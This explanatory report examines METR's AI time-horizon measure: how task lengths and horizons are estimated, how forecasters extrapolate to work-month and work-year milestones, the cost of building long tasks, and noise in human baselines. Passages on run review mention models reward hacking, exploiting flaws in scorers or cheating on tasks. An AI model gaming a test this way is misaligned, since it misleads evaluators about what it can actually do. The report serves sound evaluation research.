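# Extrapolating AI Time Horizons Beyond the Longest Measured Tasks

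## Time horizons, milestone thresholds and the gap between them

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a job that takes a software engineer two hours. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart shows horizons growing exponentially with release date, and people often cite it in arguments about how fast AI is improving.

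Forecasters like the time-horizon scale because its unit needs little explanation. To date an AI that could replace a programmer, for example, they choose a task length that would show the ability, look up the best models' current time horizon, and work out how long the trend would take to close the gap. But the lengths they choose are mostly far longer than the tasks anyone has tested models on. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. Forecasters' central thresholds start at 167 hours, and one forecaster's range goes up to 1,200 years.

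### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts from a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a scoring program, so that people and models can attempt it under much the same conditions.

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, asks them to finish as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five, so one very slow attempt counts for less.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reports that a typical task gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the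 suite they studied, METR had no usable timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives a model six independent runs at each task, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Models do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR can fit a curve that predicts the chance of success at any task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, the 50% horizon was 56 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

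Nguyen and Fithian write the definition out formally. Let $p_j(t)$ be the average chance that model $j$ solves a task, taken over tasks that need a person time $t$. If $p_j(t)$ falls steadily as $t$ grows, the horizon at success rate $q$ is

$$\mathrm{th}_q(j) = p_j^{-1}(q),$$

and the usual time horizon is the case $q = 0.5$. The average in this definition runs over some population of tasks, which means that a horizon belongs to a model and a kind of task together. A model has no horizon in general. The definition also presupposes that tasks of length $t$ exist to be tried. Above the longest task in the suite, $p_j(t)$ is an assumption about the shape of the curve.

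### What the number does not mean

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and defined it in much the same way, but people have misread it ever since. Nine months after the paper, Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors, listed corrections in a note for METR. METR also keeps its own list beside the chart.

Kwa describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. When models solve a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up less.

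A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore comes mostly from differences between tasks, and only partly from chance variation between attempts at the same task.

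The horizon also varies greatly with the kind of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even the software tasks are more self-contained than most paid work, because they require no prior knowledge of a codebase, have a clear goal and involve no colleagues. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do an experienced employee's full day of work. It also found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

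Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to notice. He adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

The definition of a single task matters especially once task lengths reach weeks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people (or copies of a model) could divide them up. It counts work as one long task only if each step depends on the last, as in debugging a complex system where every repair uncovers a new fault. Saying that a model has a work-month horizon is therefore a much stronger claim than saying it can produce a month's worth of output.

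Last, time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### How a milestone becomes a length

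METR itself proposed the first threshold, a horizon of one month. In the 2025 paper, its researchers asked when models would reach it, counting a month as 167 hours because people cannot work around the clock. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes their two reasons for choosing a month. The first came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would also surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. The second was that new hires start to be worth their pay after about a month, so a model with a month-long horizon might pick up the context of a workplace as they do.

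The employment comparison is the weaker of the two. METR deliberately leaves workplace context out of its tasks, so a long horizon on them is no direct evidence that a model can acquire that context. Ngo's argument is about what a month of work involves, and it holds if the month-long test tasks involve the same things.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The turning point in its forecast is the "superhuman coder", an AI at least as good at coding as the best human programmers. The group thought this was a higher standard than METR's threshold, which stood for economically transformative AI, and so expected it to require a longer horizon. One expert it consulted estimated that the required horizon was six weeks on average, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two work years). The estimate is a lognormal distribution,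 meaning that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. Its midpoint on the logarithmic scale is about 250 hours, and each end of the interval is four doublings away.

This range is very wide. A 50% horizon of 27 hours already exceeds its lower end, but the comparison is generous because the group charted 80% horizons, which are shorter. The upper end of the range is still more than seven doublings away.

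Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, gave a range for the threshold that reached 1,200 years, or about 2.4 million working hours, which is more than sixteen doublings above 27 hours. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a few months in real work, but he was unsure how well METR's test tasks represent real work. If they represent it poorly, a model might have to reach a horizon of 1,200 years on the tests before it had a horizon of a few months in practice.

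According to the AI Futures Project, people do not seem to have a time horizon in the sense that models do. Someone stuck on a hard task can usually do better by spending more time, whereas a model's score levels off. When METR ran its own procedure on people, their horizon came out at about one hour. The AI Futures Project attributes this to volunteers giving up, since they had little reason to spend months on artificial problems for limited pay. The measured human horizon therefore can't serve as the threshold for models to cross. The group also expected progress to get easier at longer horizons, because the skills needed for a one-year project, such as planning, record-keeping and learning along the way, would also be enough for a much longer one. If that is right, later doublings are easier than earlier ones, and distant thresholds are closer than they appear.

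The same group's later AI Futures Model forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't include a task length, so to predict the date from METR's trend, the modellers have to decide which time horizon corresponds to it. Kwa doubts that multi-year horizons have a settled meaning. He asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project with no feedback. He thinks there is no right answer because METR's suite had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a person.

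By November 2026 the group had come to rely mainly on other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with most of the gain due to AI. They supported it with extrapolations of research judgement, of the productivity gains that staff report, and of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated.

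### Three suites

The apparent gap to a threshold depends on which task suite was used to measure the starting time horizon. METR has used three suites, TH1, TH1.1 and TH2.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. TH1.1 increased the number of tasks from TH1's 170 to 228, and the number of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. None of the 31 exceeds 30 hours. TH2 added far longer tasks, the longest estimated at 200 hours, and more open-ended ones.

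| Suite | Released | Long tasks | Leading 50% horizon | Doublings left to a work month (167 h) | Doublings left to a work year (2,000 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 (170 tasks) | March 2025 | 14 of 8 hours or more | 4.8 h (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| TH1.1 (228 tasks) | January 2026 | 31 of 8 hours or more, none above 30 | about 12 h (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| TH2 | November 2026 | longest put at 200 hours | 27 h | 2.6 | 6.2 |

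The TH1.1 row uses Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR later added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. A time horizon of one work month is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours.

The rows differ partly because the models improved and partly because METR changed its set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1, a rise of 0.6 doublings with no change in the model, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

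The TH2 figure of 27 hours also covers a narrower class of work than the suite's make-up might suggest, because it applies only to verifiable tasks, those with clearly checkable results. Models did much worse when METR gave them work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Forecasters who want to know when AI can automate research would also need a horizon for tasks like these.

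### Two extrapolations that look alike

People use the phrase "extrapolating time horizons" for two different operations, and the errors in them have different causes.

Curve extrapolation estimates the time horizon of a single existing model. METR fits a curve of success rate, which falls with task length, to the model's results on tasks up to some maximum length, and the curve crosses 50% near or beyond that maximum. The horizon then depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are few tasks or none. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's data with estimated lengths above 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than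 twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

When the best models pass most of the hardest tasks, the suite is saturated, and small decisions by the analyst start to affect the estimated horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older ones. More runs of the same model would not have helped much, because finding where its success rate falls to 50% requires longer tasks.

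Forecasters use trend extrapolation to predict the time horizons of models that nobody has built yet. They plot measured horizons against the models' release dates, fit a line on a logarithmic scale, and extend it into the future. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in measuring any one horizon. METR found the exponential growth afterwards by comparing the estimates, and that growth could stop or speed up even if the measurements were correct.

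*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, gives an unusually clearly labeled example of trend extrapolation. It extends the trend line to a workday of 8 hours, a workweek of 40, a work month of 167 and a work year of 2,000. It excludes every model with a measured horizon above 16 hours, which keeps unreliable curve readings out of the trend. Its error bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, and the paper warns that they reflect variation across models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks. A reader who treated such a band as the whole error in a milestone date would be far too confident.

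The date at which an extrapolated trend reaches a milestone depends on its starting point as well as its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates METR's figures with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 7.5 doublings below a work month, an error of that size was a sixth of the remaining distance. With 2.6 doublings left, it is nearly half. Kwa has always cared more about the slope than about any one model's exact horizon, which is right for thresholds many doublings away, but the starting point accounts for more of the error as models approach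 a work month.

METR also could not have used TH1.1 to confirm that a model had reached the work-month threshold, because a work month is more than five times as long as the suite's longest task. Forecasters were using trend extrapolation to predict a measurement that METR could have made only by curve extrapolation. The 200-hour tasks in TH2 put the work month just inside the tested range, but a work year is still ten times as long as the longest task in TH2.

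Every forecast of a milestone date from test results requires the same steps. Researchers build tasks long enough to challenge the models, then time people on them or estimate how long people would take. They fit a success curve to place current models on the time-horizon scale, using evidence from outside the task suite if necessary. This gives the starting point. The forecaster then sets the threshold by judging what real project work a long test task corresponds to, and chooses a trend to extrapolate from the starting point to the threshold.

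## What it costs to build and run longer test tasks

METR's suites contain few long tasks because long tasks are expensive. Several kinds of work add to the expense, and some of these costs grow much faster with task length than others. In Daniel Filan's September 2025 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher who helped build the suites, said he thought creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part. He expected payments to baseliners, the hired experts who are timed as they attempt the tasks, to exceed the cost of creating tasks at some point as tasks stretched to weeks or months.

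### Making one long task

One typical long task comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that METR released in late 2024. The person or model attempting it has to unscramble a neural network's embeddings (the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs). Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well.

METR can write such a problem from scratch or adapt a piece of real work. Rein likes real work because it already exists and is more likely to resemble what people do in their jobs, though METR still has to port it into its own framework. Either way, the problem has to be hard to divide, and a newcomer has to be able to start from the written instructions alone. The designer also needs to know that the task can be done. A colleague can check a one-hour task in an afternoon, but someone has to spend five weeks solving a 200-hour task unless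 the designer starts from finished work.

Each task also needs an environment, meaning the files, software and computing power with which every attempt starts. The work of setting it up depends more on the kind of task than on its length, but the environment also has to stay the same for as long as the suite is in use. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that some of METR's tasks rely on outside websites, so their difficulty can change after the baseliners attempt them. Expensive baselines make this worse, because METR has to keep using them for longer to justify their cost.

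The software that runs the agents is also part of the environment. For TH1.1, METR replaced Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the switch affected results, METR ran five models on the same TH1 tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while OpenAI o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. These shifts were well within the error bars, but two of the five models scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR took this as a sign that those two models were sensitive to the scaffold, the program that passes a model its instructions and carries out its actions.

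Someone then has to write a program that scores the result. Rein gave this as one reason METR concentrates on software, since it is very hard to write code that judges whether fiction is good. A scorer that tests a finished product need not be much longer for a product that took a month than for one that took a day. But a bigger product probably gives a model more ways to pass the tests without doing the work, so the scorer needs more checking.

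Tasks often turn out to be faulty even after they have been checked. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed another 53, so two in five had to be removed or changed within ten months. The usual causes were confusing instructions, errors in the scorer and tasks that models could easily cheat on. METR also revised the human time for 26 of the 53 changed tasks. Such corrections are a small matter for a ten-minute task, but if someone finds an ambiguity in a 200-hour task after two people have worked through it, METR may have lost 400 hours of paid work. Long tasks therefore need far more thorough checks before METR times anyone on them.

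### Paying people to attempt it

Baseliners' pay is the cost that grows most directly with task length. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

Costs rise faster than task length. Rein told Filan that longer tasks require people with more specialised expertise, who charge more and fail more often. METR uses only the times from successful attempts, so if half of the attempts fail and METR pays for the full time, each usable measurement costs twice as much.

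Baseliners sometimes get bored, or decide that a task is too hard and stop. METR pays bonuses for success to keep them going, but Rein noted that bonuses can also lead people to drop a hard task early and collect bonuses on easier ones. Recruitment also gets harder once a task takes longer than a weekend. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many of them would have to quit their day jobs.

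Rein roughly recalled that the baselines for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute, cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars in total. METR's staff also spent a lot of time on them. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that the baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete, and predicted that constructing and baselining tasks would get exponentially harder.

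### Running the models and checking the runs

METR pays for a baseline once, but it must run the agents again for every new model. In 2025 it limited each attempt to about 8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Rein said that at that limit, a run on one of the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert.

Agent runs can still cost more in total than the human baselines. Suppose a run costs a tenth as much as a human attempt. Six runs of a task by one model then cost 0.6 of an attempt, so running four models costs more than two baselines. METR re-estimated 14 models for TH1.1, which on these assumptions would have cost about four times as much as the baselines. The true ratio may be much lower, since a tenth was Rein's upper limit. But he fully expected very long tasks to become expensive for models too, because models are getting better at using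 extra computation.

METR also can't always repeat old runs. Of the 33 models with a TH1 horizon, 19 got no TH1.1 horizon. Some were no longer available, others would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and the rest were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. Each time METR replaces a suite to add longer tasks, it loses some of the older results that support the trend.

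METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. Staff arrange access to the model, try it on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they launch about 1,000 runs. In theory these should finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. This stage takes more time with longer tasks. A model that works five times as fast as a person would still need 40 hours for a 200-hour task, and a crash near the end would waste most of that time.

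Afterwards the staff look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. They flag suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and their own reading, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding the scores. A run scores zero if the model cheated, although, as *Exploring the capabilities spike* notes, the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The staff also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Longer tasks probably take more work to review too, because their runs leave longer records to read.

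METR doesn't have the staff to measure a time horizon for every model release. In 2026, its list of recent models without one included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### How few long tasks there are

With costs this high, METR's suites still have few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, pointed out that TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons during 2025. Only 6 of these were between two and four hours long, and most of those were cybersecurity contests.

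Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all 6. The essay's author suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in hacking, for safety reasons. If so, a gap in one skill looked like a general limit at around two hours. The band has too few tasks to distinguish the two. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their list of reasons people over-interpret time horizons.

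A band with few tasks is also easy to train for. METR has published a short description of each HCAST task, and the essay argued that a company could use these to collect similar problems and train on them, and that one or two extra successes would then raise its model's horizon significantly. This could happen without any intent to game the measure, since most of the tasks are in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies work on anyway. METR keeps some tasks private, but to protect them it has to find a host that retains no data whenever it tests an open-source model, which adds work to each evaluation.

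Most lengths for tasks of eight hours or more are estimates. TH1.1 has more than twice as many of these tasks as TH1, but METR had human times for only 5 of them, compared with 6 in TH1.

METR expanded its test suite cheaply because it did not have to create new tasks. All 73 tasks added in TH1.1 came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, and they had since passed its quality checks. With the larger suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had no tasks to add that were longer than those already in the suite, so the suite still stopped at about 30 hours.

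TH1.1 was useful for measuring the best models for only a few months. By spring 2026, they could reliably do all but about a dozen of its tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR employee. To measure more capable models, METR needed tasks that did not yet exist, such as the 200-hour ones it later added in TH2.

### The price of a suite of 200-hour tasks

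The METR employee's essay also estimates that a more modest step, collecting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task development. At a million dollars, that is a little over $310 an hour, about six times the minimum Lee reports. The gap is plausible because the essay's estimate is for specialists.

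The table applies both rates to longer tasks, with two attempts at each task.

| Suite | Hours of human work | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $310 an hour | Working time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks of 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 | $1.0 million | 4 days |
| 30 tasks of 200 hours | 12,000 | $600,000 | $3.7 million | 5 weeks |
| 30 tasks of 2,000 hours | 120,000 | $6 million | $37 million | 1 year |

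The middle row is roughly the least METR would need to measure a work-month horizon with timed tasks. It amounts to six years of one person's work and assumes that every attempt succeeds. It also includes few attempts per task. A typical task in METR's earlier suite had about four, and four attempts at each 200-hour task would double the cost to $7.4 million at the higher rate.

An evaluator with enough money could shorten the project by hiring 60 people at once, but couldn't shorten a single attempt, because METR chooses tasks that people can't divide up. On TH1.1 data, the best horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. At those rates, it would grow by 20 to 30% during a five-week attempt, which is tolerable, but by a factor of 7 to 17 during a year-long one. A suite of 2,000-hour tasks might therefore be out of date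 before its first baseliner finished. The METR employee's essay describes this danger for benchmarks in general.

So for work-month tasks, timing people is expensive but possible. For work-year tasks it looks close to hopeless.

### Cheaper routes

Asking an expert to estimate a task's length avoids paying someone to complete it. Rein described one task that, as far as he remembered, had an estimated length. It uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and the aim is to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Rein thought it required a lot of expertise more than a lot of steps. The length of a task like that is hard to guess, because someone who knows the right attack may need far less time than someone who has to search for it. Estimates are also noisier than measured times, and they may miss problems with the task itself. A person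 who works through a task for weeks will probably notice if the instructions are ambiguous or the scorer is wrong, but an expert who only reads the instructions may not.

A language model can make the estimates for even less money. *WeirdML Time Horizons* did this for a separate benchmark and got a surprisingly good fit with a single curve, for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. Its horizons are not directly comparable with METR's, because the language model estimated times for a median AI researcher working without AI assistance, whereas METR timed experienced contractors and let those working on RE-Bench use language models. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter on METR's scale and the same model gets a lower horizon. Cheap estimates like these can show a trend within one benchmark, but they are a poor way to check whether a model has reached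 a threshold stated in METR's hours.

Rein said METR was also considering tasks taken from work that people have already done. MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a version of this idea, in which the model has to rebuild an existing piece of software. Because the program already exists, the task is known to be possible, and the scorer can compare the rebuilt version's behaviour with the original's. The original's size also gives some basis for guessing how long a person would need, though nobody has timed a person rebuilding the program under test conditions. The task leaves out the work of deciding what the program should do, and if the original is public, the model may have seen its code in training.

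Other problems come with a human record, such as the best known solution to an optimisation problem. Scorers can compare the model's result with the record without paying a baseliner. But a record often represents years of work by many people who never logged their time, so although beating it shows that the model is very good at that problem, we can't convert that result into a time horizon.

A reader of the METR employee's essay suggested testing models on unsolved problems, as the First Proof project does in mathematics. No human completion times exist for these problems. Each problem can also be used only once, because a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. But several current models can attempt it at the same time, so the method is better for comparing models than for following a trend.

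Language models could also take over some of the evaluators' work. Rein mentioned having them grade results, which would allow tasks that no ordinary program can score. But Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests of November 2026, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models did even worse at designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful.

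This is unfortunate because creating tasks was the largest cost on Rein's list. Designing a whole evaluation is a broader job than writing one task to a set pattern, and models may already help with parts of it, such as building environments. But the designer of a 200-hour task has to know that it is possible, that it takes about 200 hours and that it has no shortcut. A model that can't do the task itself would have trouble confirming any of this.

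## How long the tasks take people: baselines and estimates

A model's time horizon depends on how many hours METR has assigned to each task. If every task length were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and running the models more times would not reveal the error. An error that affected long tasks more than short ones would also change how fast horizons appear to grow.

### How METR sets a length

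For most tasks, METR estimates length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised edition of METR's original paper, reports more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were on the 66 shortest tasks, which take between 1 and 30 seconds, and nearly all succeeded. Of the 558 attempts on longer tasks, 286 succeeded. METR therefore bases its lengths for the longer tasks, the ones that matter to forecasters, on about half of the attempts.

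The baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR reports that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Thomas Kwa points out in his note for METR that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster. If they were the baseliners, the measured task lengths would be shorter, and so would every model's time horizon.

Familiarity with the work can matter even more than skill. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own software fixes to both contractors and the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, a gap of roughly two to four doublings. Models did about as well on the fixes as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. METR's hours therefore reflect how long tasks take people who are new to the work.

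For RE-Bench, METR instead rates each task at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Because the length is fixed by definition, the uncertainty is in the pass mark. If the baseliners were unusually strong, the pass mark would be higher and the same task would be harder for models to pass.

If METR has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes after asking an expert. In some cases METR uses the time someone took while checking that the task worked. That person may already have known what a good solution looked like, so these times could be too short.

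### Why most of the longest tasks have no timing

In the original suite, 21 of 169 tasks (about one in eight) had no baseline. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in TH1.1 have none. That share rises to about two in five if we leave out the 66 shortest tasks, which all have human times, and it is higher still among the longest tasks.

Long tasks can end up without a measured human time because of cost and the difficulty of finding people with weeks to spare, but also because the people who try them fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, uses the curve that METR fitted to its baseliners' results. On that curve, people succeed half the time at 98-minute tasks and 22% of the time at 16-hour tasks. If four people each have a 22% chance at a 16-hour task, there is a 37% chance that all four fail, and METR then has to estimate the time.

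If we extend the curve to 200 hours, the success rate drops to about 7%, which leaves a roughly 75% chance that all four attempts would fail. Nobody has tested people on tasks that long under METR's conditions, and METR could presumably raise that rate by choosing specialists and paying them more to finish. But to be 90% sure of getting at least one completion time from four attempts, it would need people who succeed 44% of the time.

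TH2 extends well into this range. Newsroom America describes the lengths of TH2's added tasks as estimates, so its longest task times are probably mostly judgements about how long people would take. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report depends on those judgements, because the curve can show where a model starts to fail only if it includes results from tasks longer than 27 hours.

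### How far off a length can be

In March 2026 METR measured how noisy its task lengths are. It assumed that each successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It estimated the curve's standard deviation from tasks with several successful attempts and got 0.78 (in natural logarithms), which means that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length.

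METR checked its estimates in a similar way. For some tasks, a researcher had estimated the time before anyone attempted the task, so METR could compare the estimate with the time people actually took. The standard deviation was 1.05, and 80% of estimates were within about a factor of 4 of the actual time.

Averaging several attempts reduces the noise. If $\sigma$ is the spread of one attempt and $n$ people succeed, the geometric mean has a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and 80% of lengths fall within a factor of

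$$e^{1.28\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

of the truth. The table applies this to a task that really takes 200 hours.

| Basis for the length | Spread | 80% fall within a factor of | Likely length for a true 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 50 to 770 hours |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 | 75 to 540 hours |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 | 100 to 400 hours |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 | 120 to 330 hours |

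By this measure, an estimate is nearly as good as one timed attempt, which costs at least $10,000 for a 200-hour task. Paying people to attempt the task is clearly better than estimating only when several of them succeed.

The figures also fit an earlier METR observation, reported in Kwa's note, that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise task length estimates by about 25%. With a spread of 0.78 and four successful attempts per task, the expected difference is 26%.

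The accuracy figure for estimates probably overstates how accurate they are for long tasks. METR could only check an estimate if somebody later completed the task, and people complete short tasks far more often than long ones. The figure is therefore weak evidence about estimates for 200-hour tasks, which give an estimator many more steps to misjudge.

Even if we accept 1.05 for such tasks, a task estimated at 200 hours has a 43% chance of taking less than 167 hours, or one work month. So it is quite uncertain whether TH2 contains any task that long. A better curve wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian say a meaningful time horizon requires, among other things, good measurements of human times, and they assume METR's data meet this condition.

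### Why the tasks that look longest are probably shorter

Random errors in task lengths do not cancel out among the longest tasks in a suite, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. For this reason, METR thinks it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks.

Suppose a suite contains 40 tasks that really take 8 hours and 8 that really take 32 hours, with nothing longer. Suppose also that half of the estimates are right, a quarter are four times too long and a quarter are four times too short. (This gives a spread of 0.98, close to METR's 1.05.) Ten of the 8-hour tasks then get a label of 32 hours. Four of the real 32-hour tasks get the right label, two get 128 hours and two get 8 hours.

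The suite now seems to have 14 tasks of 32 hours and 2 of 128 hours, but only 4 of these 16 estimates are correct. The other 12 are too long. The suite has many more 8-hour tasks than 32-hour tasks, so far more 8-hour tasks are mislabeled as 32 hours than 32-hour tasks are mislabeled as another length.

Suppose a model solves every task that actually takes 8 hours and none that actually takes 32. It would solve 10 of the 14 tasks labeled as 32 hours, a success rate of 71%. Its measured horizon would be above 32 hours, although it can't do any task that long.

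For a model in the middle of the suite's range, errors in the length labels mostly cancel, because its failures on hard tasks labeled too short offset its easy successes on tasks labeled too long. Accordingly, METR found that length noise had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. Near the top of the suite, there are no harder tasks to provide the offsetting failures.

The 80% horizon has the opposite problem for almost every model. It depends on near-perfect results on short tasks, so a few hard tasks mislabeled as short are enough to lower it.

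### Two ways to correct for the noise

METR tried two corrections on the leading models of early 2026 and gave the most detail for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

In the simpler correction, METR capped task lengths at 8 hours, so a task estimated at 20 hours counted as 8. It chose 8 because it had good reason to think that several tasks are at least that long. The cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some stayed above 8 hours, which METR took as a sign that large overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths were not causing the high horizons.

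This is only mildly reassuring. The cap doesn't correct a task labelled 6 hours that really takes 2, a possibility METR mentions. Also, once no task counts as longer than 8 hours, any horizon above 8 hours comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from results at that length.

The other correction, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), adds noise to METR's task lengths to see how the horizon changes, because the noise already in them can't be removed. METR multiplied the lengths by random factors, based on the spreads it had measured, and refitted the horizon 200 times at each level of added noise. It left the 66 shortest tasks unchanged because they barely affect the result.

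Let $\lambda$ be the amount of added noise, so that $\lambda = 1$ adds as much again as the data already contain. METR fitted the relationship

$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{observed horizon}} = e^{\beta\lambda}$$

and then set $\lambda = -1$, which corresponds to removing the noise that is already there. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by $e^{-\beta}$.

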